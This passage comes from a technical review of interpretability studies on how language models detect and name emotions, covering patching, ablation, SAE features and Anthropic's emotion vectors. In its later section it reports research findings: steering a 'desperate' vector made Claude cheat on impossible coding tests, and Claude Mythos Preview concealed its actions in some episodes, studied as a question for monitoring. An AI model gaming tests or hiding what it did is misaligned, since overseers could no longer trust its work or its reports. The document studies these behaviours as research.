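|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief text | "grief", more often than without a patch | "grief" | same as without a patch | yes, 8 pairs |
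| Rage text | "grief", more often than without a patch | "rage" | same as without a patch | yes, 17 pairs, but not which emotion the model named |
| Neutral text | "grief", less often than without a patch | whatever the model answers for the neutral text | same as without a patch | no |
| Random activations | no improvement | no consistent emotion | same as without a patch | no |

The same-emotion pairs in the first row can't distinguish between the two main hypotheses because the source and target have the same emotion. The rage text distinguishes between them clearly, provided the researcher records the answer.

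The other two rows test whether the supposed boost depends on emotion. If a patch from a description of a lathe improved the naming of grief as much as a patch from a rage text did, salience could not be the cause. The neutral controls in AIPsy-Affect could serve as the neutral source texts. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) already uses this kind of contrast, patching between a neutral and an emotional version of the same spoken sentence.

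Activations from the neutral text are a better control than random ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting activations make models behave abnormally, which can make the results unreliable. A drop in emotion detection after a random patch might only show that the model had stopped working properly.

Another missing number is how many of the 17 target vignettes the models categorize correctly without a patch. Keeman says that the patch "boosts categorization accuracy", but the size of the boost depends on that baseline. A rise from 8 to 17 would be remarkable, but if the models already categorized 16 correctly, the patch could add at most one.

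Success rates are also a crude measure, since a patch can move a model most of the way from grief to rage without changing its top answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a continuous measure such as the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let D be the logit for "rage" minus the logit for "grief". The effect of a rage patch on a grief vignette is then

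S = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target)

where D_source and D_target come from the two texts without a patch. S is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it transfers the source's preference completely. Suppose D is −2 for the grief vignette and 4 for the rage text. If the patch raises D from −2 to 3, S is 5/6, and the patch has carried most of the difference between rage and grief. If the patch only makes the model more confident of grief, D might fall to −3, which gives S = −1/6. The sign of S would therefore separate the two hypotheses even if the top answer never changed. Keeman chose AUROC for the probes because it is a continuous measure, but reports only success rates for patching.

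The most direct test would avoid copying the whole residual stream, which inevitably mixes salience with everything else the position contains. Keido Labs lists an ongoing project, "Orthogonal Subspaces", with the finding that detection and categorisation occupy perpendicular directions in the residual stream. If so, a researcher could take a detection direction d of length 1 and copy only the source's value along it:

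x ← x_target + ((x_source − x_target)·d) d

This would change the information that later layers receive about how emotional the text is, but not about which emotion it expresses. If Keeman is right, such a patch from any strongly emotional text should help the model name grief, and one from a neutral text should make the model worse at naming it.

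## Disabling layers and features: what does naming an emotion depend on?

Patching shows that certain activations can change a model's answer, but not which parts of the model the answer depends on. Ablation tests this dependence more directly. Keeman disabled whole sublayers, and other groups have disabled single neurons or SAE features.

### Disabling one sublayer at a time

Keeman set the output of one attention or feed-forward sublayer to zero at a time, in every layer, and measured how accurately the model still named emotions. Disabling attention in layer 9 of Llama-3.2-1B instruct had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 52.5% on the keyword-rich texts (Set A) and by 91.7% on the keyword-free vignettes (Set B).

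Keeman calls a sublayer critical if disabling it lowers accuracy by more than 20%. The table shows how many critical sublayers each model has.

| Model | Layers | Attention, Set A | Attention, Set B | Feed-forward, Set A | Feed-forward, Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 16 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 16 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 32 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
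| Llama-3-8B base | 32 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(For attention in the first model on Set B, Keeman's text gives 13 instead of 12, and a figure caption gives a range of 12 to 16.)

Keeman's explanation is that keywords offer a shortcut. Without them, a small model has to combine information across nearly all its layers, so disabling almost any of them hurts performance. Larger models have enough spare capacity to work around the loss of any one layer.

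The layer 9 result is the most credible because Tak and colleagues' attention results for the same model also point to that layer.

The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret. Disabling one layer removes 6% of the layers in Llama-3.2-1B but only 2% in Gemma-2-9B, so one would expect less damage in the larger model on almost any task. Keeman also says that the critical sublayers shift from attention to feed-forward as models grow, but in both small models, more of the critical sublayers are feed-forward than attention.

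### A 91.7% drop from what?

Keeman doesn't report the models' accuracy before the ablation, or say whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to that accuracy.

If the 91.7% drop is in percentage points, this small model gave 88 fewer correct answers on the 96 vignettes, so it must have named at least 88 correctly before the knockout. That is hard to believe, since the patching results suggest that it names only about half of them correctly. Keeman also writes that the knockout "eliminates 91.7% of categorization accuracy", which sounds like a relative drop. In that case, the model could have gone from 48 correct answers to 4, from 24 to 2, or from 12 (the number expected from guessing) to 1.

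A relative drop would also distort the count of critical layers. Suppose the model initially gets all 80 texts right on Set A and 48 of 96 right on Set B. A sublayer would then be critical on Set A if disabling it led to at least 17 fewer correct answers, but on Set B 10 fewer would be enough. Any sublayer that reduced the number of correct answers by 10 to 16 on both sets when disabled would be critical only on Set B.

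Low-confidence answers are also easier to flip. Suppose "grief" leads the next emotion by 4 logits when the text has keywords and by 1 when it doesn't. Damage that lowers the "grief" logit by 2 changes only the second answer, even if the model processes both texts in the same way. So some of the extra fragility on Set B could arise because its vignettes are harder.

### Damage that has little to do with emotion

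Setting a layer's output to zero can make the model malfunction, as a patch with random activations can, because the later layers never received such input in training. Keeman repeated the experiment with random noise instead of zeros, found the same pattern but with more critical layers, and took this as evidence that the method hadn't caused the pattern. But noise is also unfamiliar to the later layers, so it could make the model malfunction too. Mean ablation is a gentler alternative that replaces a layer's output with its average over many texts. This removes what is specific to the text but keeps the output closer to its normal range.

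Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, show how a damaged model can mislead researchers. As a control, they amplified a random SAE feature while Llama-3.1-8B was writing. A panel of language models, asked which emotion each of the seven outputs expressed, chose "confusion" for six, because the text had become incoherent.

Keeman doesn't report results on an unrelated task for comparison. Set B's texts are almost six times as long as Set A's, so the 12 critical attention layers might be needed for any question about a long text. Asking where each scene takes place would test this.

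The attention weights suggest another possible problem. Keeman interprets the attention to the emotion words in the prompt, which is similar for both sets, as the model comparing its information about the text with the possible labels. If so, disabling attention could make the model lose the information that the answer should be an emotion. It might still interpret the scene with the urn correctly but answer "funeral". Keeman could check this by looking at the wrong answers.

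### Emotion neurons

Disabling individual neurons is more precise than disabling a sublayer. In *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) used synthetic dialogues labelled with six emotions to find a set of neurons that were consistently active for each emotion. They then masked different proportions of these neurons in different ranges of layers. The effect on accuracy depended on both the proportion and the layers, and they concluded that models process emotion in a complex way over many layers.

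It isn't clear what these neurons respond to. Keeman reports that Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may respond to related words or a type of sentence instead of the emotion. Masking may not settle this. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* that ordinary neuron masking has counterintuitive effects, which makes it an unreliable check. A likely reason is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so masking a "sadness neuron" removes much more than sadness.

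### Removing single features

SAE features were designed to avoid this problem. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) used them to study seven models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The first version of the study, titled *From Syntax to Emotion*, covered three models.

The researchers used 9,870 texts from four collections in which the writers had named their own emotion. Each prompt gave a text and ended with "the emotion implied is:". The researchers compared the model's logits for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. To find out whether a feature mattered, they set it to zero and measured how much these logits changed.

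Very few features had a large effect. Shu and colleagues found an average of about 3.3 causal features per layer for each emotion, although the SAEs for the Gemma 2 models have about 16,000 features per layer. Removing the causal features in early layers changed fewer than 20% of the answers, while removing those in the final layers changed around 80%.

The model may still work out the emotion before its final layers. Features in the final layers can act almost directly on the output, so removing one that promotes the word "fear" will make that answer less likely. If an early feature is missing, later layers can also recover the same information from the rest of the text.

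The emotions differ a lot in how many features they depend on. The table shows averages over 11 combinations of model and SAE, counting only features selective for an emotion.

| Emotion | Selective features | Average effect of one feature on the emotion's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.040 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.098 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.563 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.507 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.378 |
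| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.277 |

Fear is concentrated in a few strong features. Lowering the "fear" logit by 1.04 divides the odds of "fear" against any other answer by e^1.04, or about 2.8, if the other logits stay the same. Disabling an average disgust feature divides the odds of "disgust" by only 1.3. Disgust is spread over many weak features, which overlap with those for anger.

The number of selective features found for an emotion depends on the SAE and on the rule for choosing features. For the instruct version of Gemma-3-12B, one SAE gives 103 fear features with an average effect of 0.20, while another gives 20 with an average effect of 2.07. In Gemma-2-2B, disgust had fewer features than fear (19 against 30) in the first version of the study, which used a different rule, but it has more (38 against 10) in the current version. The finding that single disgust features are weak is more consistent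 than the counts.

Weak features may still contain useful information. When Shu and colleagues strongly boosted the disgust features in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score for disgust rose from 0.29 to 0.62. The average for the other emotions also rose slightly, from 0.56 to 0.60, perhaps because the model misclassified fewer disgust texts as anger. So the model had information about disgust but gave it too little weight. But strongly boosting the surprise features in the same layer lowered the F1 score for surprise from 0.30 to 0.22. The first version of the study found that surprise features are often active on texts with other emotions, especially joy, so boosting them probably makes the model answer "surprise" too often.

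### Do some features detect emotion and others name it?

Shu and colleagues also divided the causal features into those that affect all six emotions about equally and those that are selective for one. They made the division using entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If sᵢ is the share of a feature's total effect that falls on emotion i, the entropy is

H = −Σ sᵢ log₂ sᵢ

The entropy is 0 when the whole effect falls on one emotion and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 when all six shares are equal. A feature with half of its effect on fear and a tenth on each of the other five emotions has an entropy of 2.16.

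This looks a lot like the division between detecting an emotion and naming it. A feature that raises all six emotions equally can't help the model choose among them. If zᵢ is the logit for emotion i, the probability of that emotion, out of the six, is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Lowering the logits of all six emotion words by the same amount c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by e^(−c), so the probabilities computed over those six words don't change. But all six become less likely relative to other words, such as "neutral", as one would expect from a salience signal.

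Every text in the study was emotional, so the results can't show whether the uniform features respond to emotion in the text or to something that was the same in every prompt. The prompt always asks for an emotion, so a feature that signals that an emotion word comes next would raise all six words equally, even if the text were neutral.

The first version of the study gives some reason to suspect the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, 28 of the 105 causal features came from the earlier layers. Of these, 22 affected more than four emotions, and most involved syntax, such as punctuation and formatting. Shu and colleagues also found features for emotional expression in general, which are more promising candidates for salience detection. But those were in the later layers, whereas Keeman's account places detection early.

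A simple test would be to run AIPsy-Affect's vignettes and neutral controls through the same prompt and compare how active the uniform features are. If these features detect emotion, they should be much more active on the vignettes.

### Three phases, and features for festivals

In the first version of the study, Shu and colleagues also proposed that models process emotional texts in three phases. They took the short descriptions supplied with the SAEs for each layer's most active features and grouped them into topics. A language model then sorted the topics into syntax, concepts and emotion. In all three models, syntax features appeared first, then concept features, then emotion features.

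This order seems to conflict with early salience detection. Shu and colleagues argue that probes that find emotion in the middle layers are probably detecting concepts that tend to go with it. Keeman's binary probes reach their ceiling between the third and sixth layers, so they may be relying on even simpler cues.

However, the phases depend heavily on how an emotion feature is defined. The study's definition covers emotional states, affective language and explicit emotion terms, so a feature for funerals counts as a concept, not an emotion, even though readers of a keyword-free text infer grief from concepts like this. The emotion features may also appear late simply because the model is about to output an emotion word.

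Presa and de Oliveira found a similar overlap between concepts and emotions in Llama-3.1-8B instruct. They looked for the features that best distinguished scenes of a particular emotion, then checked which words each feature made more likely. The top features for three emotions turned out to represent scenes:

| Emotion | Words that the top feature promotes |
|---|---|
| Excitement | festival, concert, music, camping |
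| Boredom | wait, waiting, patience |
| Confusion | street, city, sidewalk |

These features could still help the model name an emotion, because later layers can infer excitement from a festival. But a probe that relies on the festival feature might miss the excitement of someone opening a job offer. Set B uses three topics for each emotion, which partly protects against this, though a probe could still learn a different scene feature for each topic.

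The same study suggests another explanation for Keeman's detection results. In each of its two models, Presa and de Oliveira found one feature that controls whether the model names emotions or conveys them through physical reactions and sensory detail. Keeman's vignettes use such reactions and detail, while their matched controls are much plainer. If the feature is also active when the model reads such writing, a probe could use it to separate the two sets without detecting emotion. One could check this by comparing the feature's activity on the two sets.

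### Losing one ability but not the other

Keeman measured only how well the models named emotions after each ablation, and Shu and colleagues had no neutral texts, so they could not test detection. These experiments therefore do not show a double dissociation.

After each ablation, it would be better to measure detection and naming in the model's output, by asking whether the text is emotional and, separately, which emotion it conveys. Repeating the binary probes wouldn't be enough. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, they already score perfectly at layer 4, and disabling layer 9 can't change anything in layer 4, so detection would seem to survive simply because the probes read an earlier layer.

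Keido Labs has announced a model that could help, a version of Gemma with its emotion-detection circuits suppressed. As of early December 2026, it had not appeared. Its name is Alexithymic Gemma, after alexithymia, a difficulty that some people have in identifying and describing their feelings. (The name is slightly odd, since alexithymia sounds more like a problem with naming emotions than with detecting them.)

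If suppressing detection also ruined naming, the result would fit the two-stage account, but it would also fit a single process that does both. It would be more informative if the model could still name grief but couldn't distinguish grief texts from neutral ones, because a strict two-stage account rules that out. A double dissociation would also require a second model that can detect emotion but not name it.

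Building such models may be difficult, because removing something that a probe can read doesn't always change what the model does. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) removed directions associated with empathy from every layer of several models. In Llama and Qwen, this lowered judges' empathy scores no more than removing random directions did, though some of these tests were too small to detect a modest effect. Removing one direction in Gemma did lower a classifier's score for the cognitive side of empathy, but it also shortened the responses from 100 to 66 words.

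*Centered Ablation* (2026) finds directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid from stories that imply the emotion without naming it, with 120 stories for each. It then removes one direction and tests whether the model can still write stories about each of the four emotions, which shows whether the damage is specific to one emotion. Adding neutral stories and asking the model whether a text is emotional at all could show whether it can still detect emotion when it can no longer name it.

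## Claude Sonnet 4.5: when emotional meaning depends on context

Most of the experiments so far compare texts that differ in many words, so it's hard to tell whether a model responds to the situation or to the words. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on texts with nearly the same wording but different meanings. In one experiment, they changed only a single digit.

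### How Anthropic made the emotion vectors

The researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "calm" to "vindictive" and "worn out". Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in total, each about a character who feels that emotion. Every emotion has the same topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, so the vector for "angry" shouldn't just pick out quarrels about fences.

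They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations at each layer over all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. If mᵢ is the average for all the stories about emotion i, its emotion vector is

vᵢ = mᵢ − (m₁ + … + m₁₇₁)/171

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

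Some differences unrelated to emotion still affected the vectors. To reduce their effect, the researchers generated neutral dialogues about topics such as programming and geography. They found the main directions in which the activations varied across these dialogues, enough to account for half the variance, and removed those directions from every vector.

To measure an emotion in a new text, the researchers computed how closely the model's activations align with vᵢ, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Unlike Keeman's prompts, the new texts are mostly ordinary user messages, and none of them include an instruction to identify an emotion.

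### Did the stories name the emotion?

In the prompt given in its appendix, Anthropic told Claude to write the stories without ever using the emotion word "or any direct synonyms of it", and to convey the emotion only through things like behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. Keeman's paper on AIPsy-Affect is therefore wrong about the instructions when it lists these stories among the collections that mark the target emotion with explicit vocabulary. The stories are, however, less strictly controlled than Keeman's vignettes.

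The ban covered only the target emotion, so a story about desperation could mention fear. Claude also didn't always follow it. Among the 60 sample stories in the appendix, one for "happy" describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted", and one for "calm" describes a man's posture as "relaxed". The stories also describe internal states (one coach's chest "felt hollow"), which Keeman's rules forbid.

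Even a perfect ban on emotion words would leave many words associated with emotion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much information such words carry by using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all the words in a story, which discards word order and involves no language model.

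Anthropic had released only samples of its stories, so Barenholtz used stories from a replication that gave the same prompt to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, for 12 emotions. The replication discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion, which the prompt forbade. On the remaining stories, the averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. They identified the correct emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for uniform guessing.

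Barenholtz also built a direction for each emotion from the vector of its name, without using any stories. These directions gave the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time. A story about grief therefore has many words that tend to occur near "grief", even when "grief" never appears.

These results come from different stories than Anthropic's, and Claude's activations may well contain much more than averaged word vectors do. But the results show that forbidding emotion words doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. They also suggest how well the missing word-based baseline might do on Keeman's Set B.

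### Twelve prompts that imply an emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested the vectors on 12 user messages, each of which is supposed to suggest one emotion without naming it.

| Intended emotion | Situation | Wording that suggests a feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | a daughter's first steps | "precious moments" |
| Inspired | a documentary about people who rebuilt their lives | "motivation" |
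| Loving | 30 years of marriage | "I still feel grateful" |
| Proud | a son with learning disabilities graduates top of his class | "celebrate" |
| Calm | tea and a book while it rains | "quiet afternoon" |
| Desperate | no job, no savings and an eviction notice | "I don't know what to do anymore" |
| Angry | a coworker wins promotion with stolen credit | "I want to scream" |
| Guilty | a forgotten birthday | "I feel terrible" |
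| Sad | the death of a dog after 14 years | none |
| Afraid | a break-in while the phone is dying | none |
| Nervous | an interview for a dream job | worrying about what could go wrong |
| Surprised | a friend's life story turns out to be false | none |

Each message generally activated the matching vector, though situations such as betrayal produced more mixed patterns. The vectors came from stories but also worked on short first-person requests.

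This isn't a strict test of text without emotion words, though. "Grateful" is one of the 171 emotion words, and it falls in the same cluster as "loving" when the researchers group similar vectors. "I feel terrible" and "I want to scream" don't name guilt or anger, but they reveal that the user feels bad. The messages about the dog, the break-in and the friend are much better examples.

The researchers took these measurements at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply. All 12 messages activated the "loving" vector there, which the researchers interpret as preparation for a caring answer. In a separate test with eight messages, emotion readings at this colon correlated with those in Claude's reply at r = 0.87, while readings at the end of the user's message correlated with them at r = 0.59. So the "sad" reading for the message about the dead dog may partly come from the condolences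 Claude is about to offer, rather than from recognising the user's grief.

### One digit and a dangerous dose

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to meaning by writing messages in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion readings change with the dose.

The researchers examined a second Tylenol message layer by layer. The user feels "really great", has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, is no longer in pain and wants help getting more. The usual limit for adults is 4,000 mg a day, so the larger dose is dangerous. The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so scoring them one by one would give almost no sign that the 8,000 mg version is frightening. Barenholtz acknowledges that averaged word vectors can't test scenarios like this.

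At the digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference between the versions. The "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg only in the late layers, and the difference was largest just before Claude's reply. The difference was already present during the user's message, so it can't come entirely from the tone of the reply.

The lack of a difference at the digit isn't very informative by itself. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the "8" can't depend on "mg" or "Tylenol", which come later, and no layer could determine that the number is a dose. The later tokens are a fairer test, because attention can carry information about the digit forward to them. Even there, the "terrified" reading was higher only in the late layers.

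This is good evidence that the late layers combine the dose with the drug. However, the layer-by-layer analysis covers only one pair of messages.

### The anniversary party and the word "not"

Another pair of messages begins with a couple who have been married for ten years. In one, things between them have been "really hard" lately, and in the other they have been "really good". Both then continue with the same words about a big anniversary party with friends and live music.

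At "hard" or "good", the "happy" reading differed most between the two versions in the early layers. During the description of the party, the difference almost disappeared in the early layers but remained in the late layers, where it was largest at "throwing" and smaller afterward. Just before the reply, the "happy" reading was much higher in the "good" version. So the early layers mostly respond to the current word, while the late layers use the state of the marriage when processing the party.

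The researchers also compared users who say they feel an emotion with users who say they don't. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar readings for both. By the late layers, the reading had fallen to nearly zero when the word came after "not".

However, even the early layers distinguished the two versions at "now", the last word of the user's statement. Early layers can therefore combine some words, at least when one of them is a common, nearby word like "not".

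In 16 other scenarios, two people feel different emotions. When a later sentence refers back to one of them, for example with "her", the model's representation of that person's emotion is weak in the early layers and stronger in the later ones. A pronoun has no emotional meaning of its own, so the model has to retrieve the emotion from earlier in the text.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that early layers encode the emotional connotations of words regardless of context, and later layers determine which emotion is relevant in context. Their results fit this conclusion well, except at "now".

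### Can early layers still detect emotion?

This conclusion fits poorly with the two-stage account. Keeman's binary probes reached ceiling performance 9% to 38% of the way through the models, on vignettes whose emotion is supposed to depend on the situation.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. "Terrified" is a specific emotion, and the two-stage account also places specific emotions later. The models are very different too, and Sofroniew and colleagues mostly describe layers as early, middle or late, so it isn't clear exactly where Keeman's 9% to 38% would fall in Claude.

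The results could also both be right because the vignettes have many more clues. Dozens of words in a vignette may hint at trouble. Suppose each hint, taken alone, separates emotional from neutral texts by only half a standard deviation. One hint gives an AUROC of 0.64. If the hints are independent, n of them together separate the texts by 0.5√n standard deviations, so

AUROC = Φ(0.5√n/√2)

which is 0.94 for 20 hints and 0.99 for 50. Early layers could then detect emotion in a vignette by adding up many weak clues, each of which needs little or no context. The Tylenol message has only one clue, the digit, and it means nothing without the words around it.

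An explanation less favourable to Keeman is that the early probes detect only vocabulary. Adding up the signals from 50 ominous words would give the same AUROC even if the early layers contained no information about the events described.

This second explanation seems more likely for the first few layers. Averaged word vectors do well on similar stories, and Keeman's early probes scored vivid but unemotional texts higher than the later probes did. But the early effect of "not" is a reason not to rule out the first explanation.

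### An experiment that could decide

A good test would use pairs of texts that have the same words in a different order, where only one text in each pair is emotional. For example, a woman might have "taken two tablets and left forty in the bottle" or "taken forty tablets and left two in the bottle". Any program that averages or counts words gives both versions the same score, so its AUROC over a set of such pairs is exactly 0.5.

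The researcher would write pairs with one such reversal and longer pairs with six, train binary probes on Keeman's vignettes and controls, and apply those probes to the new pairs without further training. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a probe at an early layer, such as layer 4 of Llama-3.2-1B instruct.

| What the early layers contain | One reversal | Six reversals |
|---|---|---|
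| Vocabulary only | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Weak information about the situation | slightly above 0.5 | well above 0.5 |
| A full understanding of the situation | near 1.0 | near 1.0 |

Under all three explanations, late probes should separate the pairs. If they don't, the model probably doesn't capture what the texts mean, and the early result is uninformative. A model with one billion parameters may not have learned that forty tablets are dangerous, so the experiment should include larger models. The final question in the prompt should be unrelated to emotion.

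*Gemotions* shows that Anthropic's method also works on Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose weights are public. Researchers could therefore compare binary probes and emotion vectors on the same pairs in one model.

### Why these vectors can't easily show salience

The emotion vectors alone couldn't settle the question, because of how Anthropic made them. Suppose the average activation for emotion i is

mᵢ = c + s + eᵢ

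where c is what all the stories share as stories, s is a signal that the text is emotional, and eᵢ is specific to the emotion. The average over all 171 emotions is c + s + ē, where ē is the average of the eᵢ. Subtracting it gives

vᵢ = eᵢ − ē

This method removes the salience signal s from every vector, even if the model has a strong general signal for emotion in its early layers.

The vectors also add up to zero, because each is a difference from their average. For any activation x, the products x·vᵢ must therefore add up to zero too. If "terrified" and "desperate" go up, others have to go down, so a text can't raise all 171 at once. (This is only approximate for cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of each vector.)

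Part of a salience signal could remain in the vectors if the signal is stronger for some emotions than for others. Terror may produce a stronger signal than boredom, for example, and that difference would remain. But a signal equally strong for every emotion would disappear completely.

To look for s, one could subtract the average for neutral stories instead of the average across emotions. Anthropic's neutral texts are dialogues between a person and an AI, so using them would also capture the difference between dialogue and fiction. Neutral stories on the same 100 topics would be much better. One could then test whether the resulting direction separates the doses in the Tylenol messages earlier than the "terrified" vector does.

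### Emotions or situations?

Even in the late layers, the vectors may represent aspects of the situation rather than emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model has a richer representation of the situation, including how few options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories would capture part of this representation. Each emotion vector would capture only its projection onto one direction.

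In the Tylenol experiment, "terrified" would then be high because the model represents a dangerous overdose, and dangerous situations tend to appear with terror in its training text. This is close to the appraisal account, except that for Peiris, the representation of the situation drives the model's behaviour directly, and the emotion is only correlated with it.

Peiris's evidence comes mostly from how models behave. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the "desperate" vector from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude's cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70%. But when Claude cheated after they strengthened the vector, its text often showed no emotion. Peiris argues that a real representation of desperation should have made the text sound desperate.

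This argument is weak because a desperate person can also cheat calmly. Peiris later describes the result as a change in the tone of the output without a change in behaviour, but the behaviour changed and the tone did not.

Peiris has better evidence from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding directions for negative emotions such as paranoia made that model stop and think before destructive actions, and so did adding a direction for perfectionism, a personality trait. Peiris suggests that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context. That would explain why such different directions have the same effect, though they might also work through separate mechanisms.

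The main test Peiris proposes uses episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes using SAE features for concepts such as concealment and avoiding suspicion, but didn't report emotion vector activations. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, the vectors would be unable to measure something important about the model's behaviour. Anthropic has the episodes and both tools, so, as Peiris notes, it may already have the results.

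Flat emotion vectors during concealment would make it harder to catch misbehaviour by monitoring emotions. But they wouldn't show that the "desperate" or "terrified" vectors merely track the situation, because concealment may not involve much emotion. *When emotion descriptors fail* raises a related doubt about whether human emotion labels fit vectors that affect behaviour such as reward hacking, which has no clear human counterpart.

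Peiris also proposes checking whether SAE features for cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. That order wouldn't settle the matter either, because if the model evaluates a situation before deriving an emotion from it, as appraisal theory suggests, features representing the situation should become active first even when the emotion affects what happens next.

Changing one representation while holding the other fixed would be more informative. In the Tylenol message, a researcher could keep the dose at 8,000 mg, reset the "terrified" component to its value for 1,000 mg, and ask the model which emotion the situation calls for. If the model still answered "fear", it could name the emotion without that vector, perhaps directly from its representation of the overdose. If it no longer answered "fear" but could still explain that the dose was dangerous, the emotion vector would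 be contributing to the answer separately from the representation of the overdose.

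## One graded emotion space as an alternative to two stages

Keeman's main evidence for two stages is that models detect emotion in keyword-free text almost perfectly but are less accurate at naming it. A model with a single representation could also produce this gap. Suppose it places every text in one space according to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is (its valence), how activated or calm it is (its arousal) and how intense it is. Detecting emotion would require only a rough position in this space, while naming the emotion would require a more precise one. A model that places texts imprecisely could therefore detect emotion more accurately than it names it, even without a separate detector.

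Keeman comes close to this explanation, calling detection "a simpler computation" that should therefore emerge earlier and more robustly. Keeman also acknowledges that models of emotion based on valence and arousal might reveal patterns that eight categories miss. But the March paper doesn't test whether the difference in difficulty alone could explain the gap.

### The gap in a single space

A toy example shows that it could. Suppose the activations for each kind of text scatter around their average with a standard deviation of s in every direction. Neutral texts are centered on zero, and emotional texts are centered 4s away along an axis that all emotions share. The averages for eight emotions are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2s, at right angles to this axis.

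If the averages of two groups are a distance D apart and the noise is σ, a linear probe separates them with

AUROC = Φ(D/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. Along the shared axis, emotional and neutral texts are 4s apart, which gives 0.998. Neighbouring emotions on the circle are only 2 × 2s × sin(22.5°) ≈ 1.53s apart, which gives 0.86. The table shows what happens with more or less noise.

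| Noise σ | Emotional against neutral | Neighbouring emotions | One emotion against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 0.921 | 0.706 | 0.768 |
| s | 0.998 | 0.860 | 0.878 |
| s/2 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| s/4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

The last column, which is closest to Keeman's measure, scores each text by its position along the line from the centre of the circle to the emotion being tested. These scores can be lower than those for neighbours alone because one set of weights has to separate the emotion from all seven others.

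Halving the noise from s to s/2 shrinks the gap between detecting and naming, which is also smaller in Keeman's larger models. The last two rows come close to Keeman's scores for naming emotions in Set B, which were 0.933 to 0.954 for the 1B models and 0.981 to 0.989 for the larger ones. A single mechanism can therefore produce a gap of this size, but the match isn't evidence that models work this way, because I could have picked other distances and noise levels.

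The same table can explain the effect of keywords. Moving every emotional text halfway back towards neutral has the same effect as doubling the noise. If removing the keywords moved the texts this way in a model with noise s/2, the AUROC for neighbouring emotions would fall from 0.985 to 0.86, while detection would fall only from 1.000 to 0.998. Detection would seem unaffected by keywords, although removing them would also have halved the texts' distance from neutral along the shared axis.

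### Valence and arousal inside language models

Language models seem to arrange emotions by valence and, to some extent, by arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which Claude Sonnet 4.5's 171 emotion vectors vary most. Across the 45 emotions for which human ratings were available, the first component correlated with valence ratings at r = 0.81 and the second with arousal ratings at r = 0.66.

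Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using newly generated stories. Hollowell then compared base and instruct models of three sizes in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). Two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, were the subject of a replication by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*

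| Study | Model | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hollowell | six Gemma 2 models, 2B to 27B | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 and 0.83 at best | 0.45 at best |

Of the valence and arousal axes, only valence is robust. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it no longer lines up with the second component when the analysis includes only the 45 rated emotions. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the arousal correlation depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 for Gemma but never exceeding 0.21 for Apertus.

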